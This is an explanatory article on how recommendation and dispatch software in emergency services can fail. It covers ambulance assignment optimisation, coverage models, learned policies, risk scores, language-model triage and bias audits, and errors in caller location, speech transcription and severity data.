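# Reliability and safety of automated recommendation systems in emergency response

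## Recommendation systems in emergency work

In emergency response, a recommendation system is software that proposes an action or a ranking to an operator, who can accept or reject it. The operator may be a call-taker who answers the emergency number, a dispatcher who sends vehicles, or an incident commander in charge at the scene. The software may propose which ambulance should go to an address, which waiting patient comes first, or whether a call belongs to the police or the fire service. Much of it runs inside computer-aided dispatch (CAD), the control-room software that records calls and tracks vehicles. Some recommendation systems apply fixed rules, such as "offer the nearest free ambulance". Others use statistical models trained on past calls, and newer products transcribe and classify the caller's speech during the call.

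### One call, from pick-up to hospital

When someone rings the emergency number, the call-taker has to calm the caller, find out where they are, work out what is wrong and decide which services to involve, all at once. Fahri Gürcan, a technical specialist in Turkey's national 112 system, describes this first contact as the most critical moment of the response in *Operational challenges of large-scale emergency call systems* (European Emergency Number Association, 2026). Panic, background noise and language barriers make the caller harder to understand. Software can help by estimating the phone's position, transcribing or translating the caller's words, and highlighting phrases such as "not breathing", but the call-taker decides what goes into the record.

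Recommendation systems are also used in triage, the sorting of patients or incidents by urgency. In many ambulance services, the call-taker reads out scripted questions and the software turns the answers into a priority category. Services differ in how freely the call-taker, or a nurse or paramedic in the control room, may override that category, and the recommendation is close to a rule where overriding it needs a supervisor's approval.

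The dispatcher then matches a vehicle to the patient. CAD typically lists vehicles in order of distance or estimated travel time, sometimes after removing those whose crews lack the right skills or equipment. If the best candidate is already on its way to somebody less ill, the software may propose diverting it. The dispatcher normally makes the choice, though some services let the software assign vehicles to the most urgent calls directly.

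Mobilisation means getting the chosen crew moving. Software sends the address to a screen in the vehicle or an alarm in the station and suggests a route, which the driver can ignore. Once the crew has examined the patient, a program can rank hospitals by travel time, by the treatment each offers, or by how many ambulances are queuing outside. The crew usually chooses the hospital, within local rules about where stroke or heart attack patients go, and sometimes after speaking to a doctor.

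Each of these steps uses the result of the previous one. If the phone's estimated position is on the wrong street, the software can rank every ambulance correctly for that position and still propose the wrong one. If the call-taker records a faint when the man's heart has stopped, the dispatcher will see a low-priority job, and nothing in the list of vehicles will look wrong. An operator late in the chain often approves a proposal whose least reliable input came from a conversation that someone else had.

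### Alerts, scores, proposals and automatic actions

The outputs of these systems come in four kinds, which differ in how much they leave to the operator.

An alert only draws attention to something. In Hamilton County, Tennessee, for example, software detects keywords in live calls and notifies supervisors of critical incidents so that they can listen in, according to a March 2025 overview by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A priority score, which may be a number or a category, goes further by ranking cases. It affects people who are not on the line, because moving one caller up moves others down. A proposed assignment matches a specific resource to a specific need, such as an ambulance to an address or an Arabic-speaking call-taker to a caller. With an automatic action, the software carries out the step itself, and a person learns of it afterwards, if at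 all.

Gürcan wants AI confined to the lighter end of this range, with risk indicators presented as "contextual cues rather than automated decisions". Official descriptions tend to use similar language. *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*, a set of case studies from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), calls AI a "decision-support tool", but in several of its cases the AI acts automatically. In Monterey County, California, an AI system received 9,635 calls in April 2024. It classed 2,920 of them as non-emergencies or general queries and resolved those without a call-taker. NTIA also describes how a centre could respond to a surge of calls after a building collapse. Software would find the area producing the most calls and send every caller inside it to a recorded message with safety instructions, while callers elsewhere would reach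 a person. This would keep lines open for the rest of the city, but the callers most likely to be trapped would get a recording.

A proposed assignment differs from an automatic action because it needs a person's consent, but the difference is much less clear when that person has only seconds to decide. Suppose a dispatcher can accept a proposal with one keystroke or spend thirty seconds checking it against the map and the crew list. If one proposal in fifty is wrong and catching the error saves five minutes, checking every proposal takes thirty seconds per patient and saves an average of six. On those figures, accepting without looking is defensible if every second matters equally. For a patient in cardiac arrest, seconds don't matter equally, and the rare five-minute delay may be fatal. Checking saves time overall only if the dispatcher can tell at a glance which proposals are suspect,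 which depends on what the screen shows.

Screen design can also affect how easily a dispatcher rejects a recommendation. If the software offers a single pre-selected ambulance, the dispatcher has to build an alternative from scratch to reject it, whereas rejecting the top option of three listed with their travel times takes little effort. Some designs could send the proposed ambulance automatically unless the dispatcher cancels within a few seconds. An "accept" button is therefore weak evidence of how much control the operator has. Control is better judged by how long operators have to decide, what they can see, how often they reject proposals, and how often those rejections are correct.

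### Why emergencies are a hard case

Operators in an emergency control room have little time and a partial, possibly wrong, account of what has happened. Waiting for better information is risky because the patient may be deteriorating, and sending a crew to one incident makes it unavailable for others. Recommendation software in shops and streaming services is used under easier conditions. Someone choosing a film can browse for as long as they like, knows their own taste, takes nothing from anyone else, and wastes an evening at most if the suggestion is poor.

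Scarcity makes recommendations harder to judge, because sending an ambulance to one patient leaves fewer for others. Suppose a district has two free ambulances, one four minutes from a man with a sprained ankle and the other fourteen minutes away. The dispatcher sends the nearer one. Three minutes later a neighbour's heart stops, and the only ambulance left is fourteen minutes away. The dispatcher made no error about the ankle and the man got excellent service, so a system that scores each call separately would record his call as a success and the neighbour's wait as bad luck. A recommendation in an emergency service should therefore be judged by its effect on everyone who needs the service, including people who have not called yet.

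Recommendations are also harder to evaluate afterwards in emergency work than in retail. A shop can tell whether a customer bought the item it recommended. An ambulance service knows what happened to the patient, but not what would have happened if it had sent a different vehicle. Its records can show that a recommendation was followed and the patient died, but not whether the recommendation contributed to the death.

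### Reliability, safety and accuracy

Reliability means that a system consistently does what its designers specified, while safety means that it does not contribute to harm. People often use the two words interchangeably.

A recommendation system can be reliable without being safe. Suppose a service specifies software that proposes the free ambulance closest to the patient in a straight line. A patient collapses on a riverbank. One free ambulance is 800 metres away on the opposite bank, but the nearest bridge is six kilometres upstream. Another is two kilometres away on the patient's side. The software will propose the ambulance across the river every time, within a fraction of a second, and an engineer who tests it against the specification will find no fault. The patient waits several extra minutes because the specification was wrong.

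An unreliable system can still be safe. A dispatch program that freezes once a week is unreliable, but it harms nobody if the staff switch to paper cards within moments and no patient waits longer. Safety therefore depends on the roads, staff and procedures around the software as well as the software itself, so a supplier cannot establish it by testing the program alone. Reliability is easier to write into a contract because the parties can measure uptime and response time.

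For systems that detect or classify, such as one that listens for signs of cardiac arrest, neither word says how often the answer is right. Three measures do most of that work:

- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags. If 100 callers are describing a cardiac arrest and the system flags 85, its sensitivity is 85%.
- Specificity is the share of other cases that the system correctly leaves alone.
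- Positive predictive value is the share of the system's alerts that turn out to be correct.

Operators experience positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, most directly, and it can be surprisingly low. Suppose a system with 85% sensitivity and 97% specificity screens 10,000 calls, of which 100 concern a cardiac arrest (all figures are invented). It flags 85 of the arrests and misses 15. It also flags 3% of the other 9,900 calls, which makes 297 false alerts. Only 85 of the 382 alerts are correct, so the positive predictive value is about 22%.

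The positive predictive value also depends on how common cardiac arrest is among the calls. If 500 of the 10,000 calls were cardiac arrests, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 425 correct alerts and 285 false ones, a positive predictive value of about 60%. If a supplier tests its product on a sample with a higher proportion of true cases than a centre receives, the reported value will therefore be higher than the one the centre's staff will see. To estimate the value for its own calls, a centre has to know how common the condition is among them.

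The Monterey figures don't include these measures. NTIA quotes the county's 911 director describing the 2,920 calls resolved without a call-taker as a 30.31% improvement in operational efficiency. That percentage is 2,920 divided by 9,635. It measures the work taken off the staff, which is a real benefit in a short-handed centre, but not how many of those callers needed a person after all. If the system were right about 99% of them, it would have wrongly turned away about 29 callers that month, and whether that is tolerable would depend on what they needed help with.

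### How far centres have adopted AI

The most recent figures for the United States come from a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported on 3 December 2026 that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. A day later, SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) gave a much higher figure for what appears to be the same research, credited to APCO International, a professional association, and RapidSOS, a company that sells technology to emergency centres. Both figures could be right, since "exploring" can include activities that fall short of evaluation.

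Even the lower figure, 42%, combines centres that are evaluating, piloting or using AI. A centre evaluating AI may be comparing products it has never used on a call. A centre running a pilot is trying a tool for a limited period or on some of its calls, while a centre using AI depends on it in daily work. The share of centres with AI in live use is therefore at most 42% and could be much lower.

The respondents also felt strongly that AI should begin with call transcription, non-emergency calls and translation. They broadly agreed that it will never replace human public safety workers. Staff shortages partly explain the choice of tasks. Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* cites an earlier survey of 1,379 centre personnel, in which 74% reported open positions and 58% reported difficulties in hiring.

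Known deployments mostly use AI for routine tasks. CISA reports that an AI assistant in Jefferson County, Colorado, handles up to 40% of calls on administrative lines, and that Nashville has used live transcription since June 2024. A regional dispatch centre in Massachusetts is phasing in AI for non-emergency calls, according to Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026). None of the centres that CISA names as examples uses AI to propose which vehicle to send. Errors in routine tasks can still affect that choice, because a mistranscribed house number goes into the record the dispatcher works from. Some services have moved closer to clinical decisions. Seattle's fire department began using AI on live 911 medical calls in 2023, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026).

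New Orleans was unusual in starting with emergency calls. In summer 2026 a newspaper headline said AI would answer the city's 911 calls instead of a human, and the agency in charge, the Orleans Parish Communication District, issued a correction. TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026) describes the actual system, which had by then been running for about two years. The tool can take a call only when every human call-taker is busy and the caller is within about 200 metres of a crash already reported. It then checks whether the caller is reporting the same crash. If so, the caller may get an update; otherwise, the call goes to a person.

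The software automatically treats a call as a duplicate without an operator's approval, but the agency has placed tight limits on this action. The remaining danger is that the software will mistake a second emergency within the same 200 metres for the first. The district's director, Karl Fasold, told NTIA that the centre's AI tools had improved its compliance with call-answering times and reduced overtime. These gains are worthwhile, but neither measure would change if the software misclassified such a call.

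Surveys of "AI" also leave out a large part of the subject. A computer-aided dispatch (CAD) program that lists the nearest free ambulances by a fixed rule is a recommendation system, but a centre that uses one could truthfully answer that it has no AI, even if its dispatchers accept the program's choice of vehicle hundreds of times a day. Such software is decades old, and the London ambulance service's dispatch system failed in October 1992.

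## How software matches resources to needs

A dispatch program that offers the nearest free ambulance solves the smallest case of the assignment problem, which is the mathematical problem of matching units to needs, such as patients waiting for help. Each pairing of a unit with a need has a score, often just the travel time. The program looks for the set of pairings with the lowest total score that its rules allow.

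### The assignment problem

In its basic form the problem is:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_{i}\sum_{j} c_{ij}\,x_{ij}$$

$$\text{subject to } \sum_{j} x_{ij} = 1 \text{ for every } i, \qquad \sum_{i} x_{ij} \le 1 \text{ for every } j, \qquad x_{ij} \in \{0,1\}$$

Here $i$ stands for a need and $j$ for a unit, and $c_{ij}$ is the cost of sending unit $j$ to need $i$. The decision $x_{ij}$ equals 1 if unit $j$ goes to need $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The sign $\Sigma$ means "add up", so the top line, called the objective, is the total cost of all pairings in the plan. The constraint on each $i$ gives every need exactly one unit, and the constraint on each $j$ stops the program from sending one unit to two needs. When there are more needs than free units, no plan can satisfy both constraints, and the program needs another rule to decide which needs wait.

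Suppose that patients X and Y are both waiting and ambulances A and B are both free. The travel times in minutes are:

| | To X | To Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance A | 4 | 5 |
| Ambulance B | 6 | 15 |

A dispatcher who deals with X first and sends the nearest unit will send A, which leaves B for Y. The two waits total 4 + 15 = 19 minutes. Sending B to X and A to Y reduces the total to 6 + 5 = 11 minutes. X waits two minutes longer, but Y waits ten minutes less. A dispatcher using the nearest-unit rule misses this plan because the rule is applied to one call at a time.

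Whether the 11-minute plan is better depends on what is wrong with X and Y. Suppose a minute's delay to X matters $w$ times as much as a minute's delay to Y. Sending A to X then gives a total weighted delay of $4w + 15$, and sending B to X gives $6w + 5$. These are equal at $w = 5$, so the program should send B to X if $w$ is below 5 and A if it is above 5. If X is in cardiac arrest and Y has a broken wrist, most people would put $w$ well above 5 and let Y wait the 15 minutes.

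The weight $w$ is a value judgement and, unlike travel time, cannot be settled by measurement. Evidence helps a little. *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* (Guigues, Kleywegt and Nascimento, 2026) reviews studies showing that survival from cardiac arrest falls as help takes longer to arrive, while studies of other emergencies often found no statistically significant link between response time and survival. But even perfect survival data would not settle how to weigh a small risk of death for one patient against an hour of severe pain for another. Leaving the weight out of the software doesn't avoid the judgement, because adding up unweighted minutes is the same as setting $w$ to 1.

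In their own tests, Guigues and colleagues weight a minute's delay four times as heavily for a high-priority patient as for a low-priority one. With $w = 4$ in the example, the weighted total is 31 for sending A to X and 29 for sending B, so the program still sends B, but the totals are close. They also add a penalty of 6,000 time units for sending a basic crew to a patient who should preferably get an advanced one. If the units are seconds, a basic crew would have to reach a high-priority patient 25 minutes sooner than an advanced one to be sent instead. They offer these numbers as examples, not as guidance for dispatchers, which seems right, but any service that installs such a program has to choose some values.

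Many services aim to reach a set share of calls within a target time, so software can optimize for that instead of total minutes. The Dutch standard is 95% of the most urgent calls within 15 minutes (Jagtenberg, 2016, *Efficiency and Fairness in Ambulance Planning*). Under a ten-minute target, sending A to X produces one late arrival and sending B produces none. Under a five-minute target, each plan produces one late arrival, so they tie, even though a patient waits fifteen minutes under the first and nobody waits more than six under the second.

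### Units held back for the next call

The dispatcher in the example had both calls at once, but more often call X comes in before call Y. A program can prepare for later calls by holding back a well-placed unit. This protects coverage, which is the ability of the remaining free units to reach calls that have not come in yet.

With the same travel times, the better ambulance to send to X depends on the probability $p$ that a call comes from Y while that ambulance is still busy. Sending A to X has an expected total of $4 + 15p$ minutes, and sending B has an expected total of $6 + 5p$. These are equal at $p = 0.2$, so if all minutes count equally and $p$ is higher than that, the dispatcher should send B, the more distant ambulance. This is an uncomfortable instruction because a patient already on the line waits two extra minutes for the benefit of someone who may never call.

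A real service has hundreds of places from which the next call could come. The best-known way of handling them is the maximum expected covering location problem, or MEXCLP, which Daskin published in 1983 as a method for choosing where to station ambulances. Suppose an area with demand $d$ lies within reach of $k$ ambulances, and each ambulance is busy for a fraction $q$ of the time. All $k$ are busy with probability $q^k$, so the demand that the service can expect to cover is

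$$d\,(1 - q^k)$$

and the $k$-th ambulance contributes $d(1-q)q^{k-1}$ of it. With $q = 0.3$, the first ambulance within reach covers 70% of the area's demand, a second adds 21% and a third only 6.3%. Taking one ambulance from an area that has three costs little, and taking the last one costs a lot.

Jagtenberg points out that the formula depends on the strong assumptions that ambulances are busy independently of one another and that all are busy equally often, regardless of location. If a motorway pile-up occupies four neighbouring crews, the independence assumption fails and the formula overstates the remaining cover.

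In *Dynamic ambulance dispatching*, Jagtenberg, Bhulai and van der Mei (2016) turned this measure into a dispatch rule. Among the free ambulances that can reach the patient within the target time, the program picks the one whose departure reduces coverage least. If none can arrive in time, it applies the same test to all free ambulances, regardless of distance. In a simulation of the Utrecht region, the rule cut late arrivals by 18% compared with sending the nearest unit, but raised the average response time by 37%.

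The instruction for calls that no ambulance can reach in time must account for some of that increase. Once a call is certain to be late, further delay makes no difference to this objective, so the program can keep a closer ambulance in reserve and send one from across the region. Jagtenberg and colleagues' result shows that sending the nearest unit is far from the best choice for a service that cares only about its target, though they do not claim that services should prefer their rule. The result is also a good argument against judging dispatch decisions by the target alone.

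Guigues and colleagues measure preparedness in more detail. For each station, they calculate how often it would run out of ambulances, given how many it has, how often calls arrive and how long jobs last. Their program then minimises the sum of three things: a penalty for the assignments it makes now, a penalty for each patient it leaves in the queue, and the loss of preparedness multiplied by a weight, $\Gamma$. Somebody also has to choose this second weight, which determines how much future patients count relative to the patient now calling.

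In simulations with call data from Rio de Janeiro, the method achieved lower average costs than nine other policies in most settings. It did less well with small fleets. The calculation treats each station as if it served only its own area, but a service short of ambulances keeps sending them across the city. The method's estimates are therefore least reliable for a service with a severe shortage, although, as Guigues and colleagues say, the main problem for such a service is the shortage itself.

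### From the nearest unit to learned policies

Many ambulance services still send the nearest free unit, according to the review *Modeling IN out-of-hospital emergency medical services* (2026), even though researchers showed as early as 1972 that this isn't optimal. Fire services also typically send the closest trucks, which may leave gaps in cover for later incidents (Usanov, van de Ven and van der Mei, 2019). The rule's advantages are that it needs only vehicle positions and travel times, and that a dispatcher can check its result on a map.

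Priority rules send the nearest ambulance to the most urgent calls but not necessarily to the rest. A less urgent patient may get the least busy ambulance or, among those within a set travel time, the one whose absence would least reduce coverage. These rules depend on the priority category being right. *Two-Tiered Ambulance Dispatch and Redeployment considering Patient Severity Classification Errors* (2019) studied what an optimised policy does when some categories are wrong. The policy almost always sent the nearest suitable ambulance to patients classified as high risk, however large the classification error, but distance mattered less for those classified as low risk. A very sick patient wrongly classified as low risk may well get a distant ambulance, and a better optimiser will not prevent this.

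Expected-coverage models can also guide relocation, which means moving free ambulances between waiting places as others become busy. Under a static policy, each ambulance returns to its own base after a job. Jagtenberg cites surveys in which the share of North American operators with a dynamic policy rose from 23% in 2001 to 37% in 2009. Many of these operators use a compliance table, which lists where ambulances should wait when ten are free, when nine are free, and so on. A table is easy to explain, but it relies on the number of free ambulances changing slowly enough for crews to get into position. In a busy region, crews will be out of position most of the time. Other programs recalculate the best move from live vehicle positions. *Data for Ambulance Dispatch* (Drake, Pollitt and colleagues, 2018) describes a function in London's control room, called Active Area Cover, for maintaining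 coverage in real time.

A learned policy replaces the hand-written rule with one derived by computer from past or simulated calls. Rautenstrauß and Schiffer (2025), in *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services*, used San Francisco's 911 records to work out the best dispatch and relocation decisions if every upcoming call were known in advance. They then trained a model to imitate those decisions using only what a dispatcher could have known at the time. The model scores the possible assignments, and a conventional optimiser picks the best feasible combination.

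The learned policies cut the mean response time by up to 30% compared with two benchmarks, which both send the nearest ambulance and then return it to either a fixed station or a nearby one. With 25 ambulances instead of the actual 50 and afternoon levels of demand, the gain was much smaller, and the best policy improved on the benchmarks by 7.3% and 2.5%. With 50 ambulances, one of the simpler models, trained on data that included the aftermath of poor decisions, did 8% and 4% worse than the benchmarks.

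The simulation also assumes that ambulances drive in a straight line at 30 km/h and set off as soon as they are assigned a job. The training data came from one week in October 2023 and the test data from two weeks later the same month, so the results cannot show how the policy would perform in winter or after a new hospital opens. I read the 30% figure as evidence that current rules could be improved, rather than as a forecast of what a service would gain.

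### Risk scores and language models in the ranking

The assignment formula requires a weight for each patient, which most services take from the patient's priority category. A learned risk score provides a finer scale than the category. A statistical model uses the call record to estimate each patient's chance of a bad outcome, and the program either sorts the queue by that estimate or uses it as the weight.

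*Predicting Critical Outcomes in Suspected Cardiopulmonary Emergencies Using Dispatch Narratives* (Lyu, 2026) describes such a score for adults in Nanning, China, with suspected heart or breathing emergencies. Lyu trained the model on 28,332 calls from 2021 to 2024 and tested it on 10,191 calls from 2025. Its inputs were age, sex, time of call and which of 300 common character pairs appeared in the call-taker's notes. The AUROC, the usual measure of such a score, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had a critical outcome scores higher than one who did not. Chance would give 0.5. The AUROC was 0.681 without the notes and 0.808 with them.

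Of the 1,019 patients in the top tenth of scores, 791 had a critical outcome. Another 1,673 patients with lower scores also had critical outcomes, so a service that reserved its best crews for the top tenth would miss about two thirds of all patients with critical outcomes.

A risk score can rank patients well even if its probabilities are too inaccurate to use as weights. The share of patients with critical outcomes fell from 35.3% in the training years to 24.2% in 2025. Lyu reports a Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better) of 0.188. Giving every patient in 2025 the same probability of 24.2% would have scored 0.183. The model is useful for deciding which patients come first, but a program that multiplied its raw probabilities by minutes of delay could get the trade-offs between patients wrong. Dispatchers in Sweden have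 used a risk score for the narrower task of choosing among waiting low-acuity patients.

Language models can categorize a call from its notes or transcript, or pick the most urgent of several requests, without any training on the service's own records. Shekhar, Kimbrell and colleagues (2024), in *Use of a large language model (LLM) for ambulance dispatch and triage*, tested GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, on real ambulance requests from a large city. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, report that the model chose the same highest-priority request as paramedics in 76.5% of cases, and in 93.8% of those where the paramedics were unanimous.

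The gap between those figures may arise because the model is weaker on hard cases, or because those cases have no agreed answer for it to match. In either case, the model could agree with paramedics and still be wrong about the patient. GPT-4o Mini is also two years old, and far stronger models are now available, so the result is weak evidence of what a current model could do.

In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (May 2026), Guey, Zhang and colleagues asked eleven newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to assign one of five priority levels to invented police call transcripts. Each transcript came in two versions that differed only in a person's race, gender or religious appearance. For violence in progress, the assigned priority differed between versions by an average of only 0.015 of a level. For ambiguous calls, such as one about a man loitering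 near a monument, the average difference was 0.207 of a level.

Some of the individual changes behind these averages are large, and they go in both directions. When the man near the monument had a marker of Muslim identity, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered the priority by 1.67 levels in English and by two in Mandarin. When a man left a bag at a subway station, the same kind of marker led nine of the eleven models to raise the priority in English. Models can also be consistent but inaccurate. Guey and colleagues place their workplace hostage scenario at the top level, but the models chose the level below it, whatever the man's apparent religion.

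One way to reduce over-triage is to give the model less to decide. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, October 2026) tested language models on telephone triage, where a nurse decides whether a caller needs an ambulance, a hospital visit, an appointment or care at home. Models that answered directly had over-triage rates of up to 0.50 on one subset of cases. When the system made the model select the guideline that nurses use and work through its questions, the rate was at most 0.02, and under-triage stayed low. Over-triage makes it harder to match resources to needs, because a ranking that puts half the routine cases near the top no longer separates them from the urgent ones.

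The assignment formula requires a measure of how much more urgent one request is than another, which even a perfect ranking doesn't provide. X ranks above Y at both $w = 2$ and $w = 10$, but in the worked example those weights send different ambulances to X. A language model that only picks the most urgent request doesn't determine how much extra delay for Y is justified to reach X two minutes sooner. If the software then sends the nearest unit to the top-ranked request, it in effect makes that weight very large.

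### Three errors that look alike on the screen

Suppose the dispatcher's screen proposes A for X and B for Y, which is the 19-minute plan. The proposal is wrong because the service wants the lowest total travel time and regards the two patients as equally urgent. The software could have arrived at it in at least three ways.

The program may have used a wrong prediction. If the travel-time model predicts that B is six minutes from Y when it is really fifteen, the program compares totals of 10 and 11 and correctly picks the smaller. Faulty data about location or severity can have the same effect. The service can find such errors by comparing predicted journey times with recorded ones.

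Some wrong predictions don't change the decision. Here the decision changes only if the estimate for B's journey to Y is more than eight minutes too low. With $w = 4$, where the totals were 31 and 29, an error of just over half a minute in the estimate for A's journey to X is enough. Rautenstrauß and Schiffer point out that training a model only to minimise its prediction error ignores how those errors affect the decision. A travel-time model can be more accurate on average and still produce worse dispatches if its remaining errors occur where the choice is close.

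The software may instead have found a poor solution to the stated problem. The travel times and the objective are right, but the program takes the calls in order and never evaluates the 11-minute plan, so better data won't help. An engineer can find this error by running the same calls through an exact solver and comparing the totals.

The comparison is harder over a whole day because the best plan depends on calls that have not come in yet. In *Benchmarking online dispatch algorithms for Emergency Medical Services*, Jagtenberg, van den Berg and van der Mei (2017) calculated the best possible plan for a large Dutch service with every call known in advance. Sending the nearest unit produced about 2.7 times as many late arrivals as that plan. No dispatcher could close the gap completely, since part of it comes from not knowing future calls. But another method that also lacked advance knowledge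 reduced the ratio to about 1.9, so a good part of the gap came from the nearest-unit rule.

Finally, the program may correctly solve the wrong problem. Suppose the travel times are right and the solver is exact, but a manager has set $w$ to 6 because the service's published target covers only calls in X's category. The costs are then 39 for sending A to X and 41 for sending B, so the program sends A, which is the correct solution to the problem as stated. A missing constraint can cause the same kind of error. Checking journey records or using an exact solver will not reveal these errors, because neither tests whether the stated problem is the right one.

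Somebody has to compare the software's objective with what the service is trying to do for its patients, because the two could realistically differ. Drake and colleagues found in 2018 that national performance targets tended to shape dispatch in London.

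## Errors in location, status and severity data

A dispatch program uses records of the incident's address and priority category, each vehicle's last reported position, and whether its crew is free. An input error occurs when one of these records does not match the facts when the program uses it.

Some input records are *wrong* from the start. In Bakersfield, California, a caller who says only "Panama" might mean Panama Lane or Panama Road, but the local television station KERO reported that the dispatch system would default to "Street", the most common ending. Other records become *stale*. An ambulance driving at 50 km/h covers about 830 metres a minute, so a position three minutes old can be 2.5 kilometres out. Records can also be *missing*. One Dutch system alerted volunteers to nearby cardiac arrests by postcode, and could alert nobody when the postcode was unavailable. *Characteristics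 of a novel citizen rescue system for out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* reports that the postcode was unavailable in 15.4% of cases. *Duplicated* records count the same event more than once. If ten drivers report the same crash, the control room may open two incidents, and the software will propose an ambulance for each. A record is *misheard* when a person or program takes down a true statement wrongly, such as "fifty" for "fifteen".

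Some errors are much easier to notice than others. A blank field is visible, and a time stamp shows how old a record is, but a wrong address, such as "Panama Street" for "Panama Lane", looks as convincing as the right one.

### Where the caller is

A landline number is linked to a fixed address, but the location of a mobile call is an estimate. About 87% of Minnesota's 911 calls in 2025 came from mobile phones, according to the Minnesota Department of Public Safety. The European Emergency Number Association describes location estimates with two figures, a search radius in metres and a success rate. Both are needed, because a radius of 50 metres means little if the method achieves it on only half of calls.

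In the United States, horizontal location data for wireless 911 calls has become much more accurate. Most phones now combine satellite signals, nearby Wi-Fi networks and other sensors. The FCC's *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2025), a proposal from the US telecommunications regulator, reports that carriers' use of this method rose from 17% of wireless 911 calls in 2017 to 80% in 2022. Complaints from before the change are therefore a poor guide to current accuracy. In one such survey, reported by RCR Wireless News (2014), 54% of 911 staff called the carriers' coordinates regularly inaccurate.

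Vertical location is still a problem. The US standard is an estimate within three metres, about one storey, for 80% of calls from capable phones. An estimate that meets the standard can therefore put the caller a floor too high or too low, and one call in five may be further out. Carriers also send the height above an ellipsoid, a smooth mathematical model of the Earth's surface. Crews can't use this figure until somebody subtracts the height of the ground at that spot, and APCO, the professional association, told the FCC that few centres have the resources even to explore doing this. The FCC has proposed making carriers send the height above ground as well. Very few calls arrive with the street address and flat or room number that crews really want.

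An error of one floor will almost never change which ambulance the software proposes. The ambulance arrives on time but the crew searches the wrong floor, and a service that measures response time only until the vehicle stops will not record the delay. Even a small horizontal error can matter if the caller is near the boundary between two 911 centres' areas, because the network may connect the call to the wrong centre. Transferring such a call took about 40 seconds in a study of nearly 95,000 calls from one county in Washington State, according to the National 911 Program's *What We Learned from the GIS Assessment Project* (2023).

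### What the caller said

Speech recognition accuracy is usually measured by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. In *Does Recording Hardware Matter for Clinical Speech Recognition?*, Tran, Hu and colleagues (2026) re-enacted 35 primary care consultations, which had no sirens or panic, and found median rates between 16.7% and 20.7% across six programs. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) reports a rate of 32.4% for body-worn cameras, although the sample was only 484 words.

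A caller hiding from an intruder may whisper. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), one speech recognition system had an error rate of 61.1% on whispered speech, almost entirely from missing words, while another missed 1.8% of whispered words in the same test. OpenAI's Whisper-1 did best on whispered English, with an error rate of 7.7%, but it produced text from every clip that contained no speech. On a silent emergency call, that would add words nobody had spoken to the record.

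Word error rate gives an error in "the" the same weight as an error in a street name. In *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026) recorded 78 people saying that they were on each of 29 San Francisco boulevards, and ran the recordings through 15 models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft. On average, the models got 44% of the street names wrong. One of the better models, Whisper-Large, had a word error rate of 14% but got 27% of the street names wrong.

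Accuracy was also higher for people whose only primary language was English (64%) than for people whose primary languages did not include it (46%), though the second figure is based on ten speakers. When Zhou and colleagues looked up a small model's transcripts on a map, the average distance from the intended street was 1.26 miles for the first group and 2.4 miles for the second. They estimate that these errors would add about five and ten minutes of city driving. The averages exclude the 9% of recordings for which the map search returned no location, an error that a dispatcher would notice.

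A control room has more help identifying a location than these models did, including the phone's position, a call-taker who can ask again, and a list of local streets. But even when the researchers gave the models all 29 street names in advance, accuracy averaged only 76%. Extra training on fewer than 1,000 artificial recordings of street names helped more, raising accuracy by nearly 60% relative to the models without it for speakers whose primary language was not only English.

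Speech recognition errors rise sharply when background noise becomes louder than the speech. *Benchmarking speech-to-text robustness in noisy emergency medical dialogues* (Moser, Stanic and Sariyar, 2025) tested six systems on 99 artificial German dialogues mixed with recordings of traffic, crowds and ambulance interiors. Compared with the quietest recordings, the word error rate was about six percentage points higher when the speech was slightly louder than the noise, and about 20 points higher when it was slightly quieter. With noise from crowded indoor spaces, "intravenous" was transcribed as "intranasal" and "oxygen mask" as "oxygen mass". A system trained specially on German rescue dialogues did worst, 52 points behind the best system, probably because it had less than two hours of such speech to learn from. The speech in the test was synthesised, so error rates could well be higher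 for real callers in pain.

Speech recognition is initially much less accurate for some accents. *TRIDENT* (2025), a design for handling emergency calls from Caribbean speakers, cites a word error rate of 89% for Jamaican Patois, which extra training reduced to 30%. A 2019 memo in Seattle had already warned of bias based on accents, according to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026).

Translation software can make errors that neither the dispatcher nor the person texting can see. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes a visit to a 911 centre in Ohio that accepts text messages in 55 languages. The software handled Arabic only in its Modern Standard form, which people rarely use in text messages, and Nepali only in the Devanagari script, although most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters. The dispatcher sees the original and the translation but usually cannot read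 the original. The person texting sees neither the translation nor the language that the software has detected. Nobody was measuring how often the translations were right, so the error rate is unknown.

### How ill the patient is

Severity is harder to check than location because the caller may not know how serious the emergency is. In one English region in 2013 and 2014, call handlers sent a cardiac arrest response to 72.8% of 184 patients in cardiac arrest, according to *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest*. Callers described 79.8% of the patients as unconscious with absent, ineffective or noisy breathing. At least 7% of the patients therefore got the wrong response even though the caller had described the signs of cardiac arrest. Better transcription would not have helped these patients, because the error was in how the callers' descriptions were categorised.

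Language barriers also affect severity records. Call-takers in King County, Washington, sent different levels of crew to callers with and without a language barrier, even when their complaints were similarly serious, according to *The Need for More Prehospital Research on Language Barriers*. Police calls can be misclassified too. A 99-year-old woman in Milwaukee waited three hours for police after a 911 call was misclassified, according to EMS1's *Woman, 99, waited 3 hours for police* (2026).

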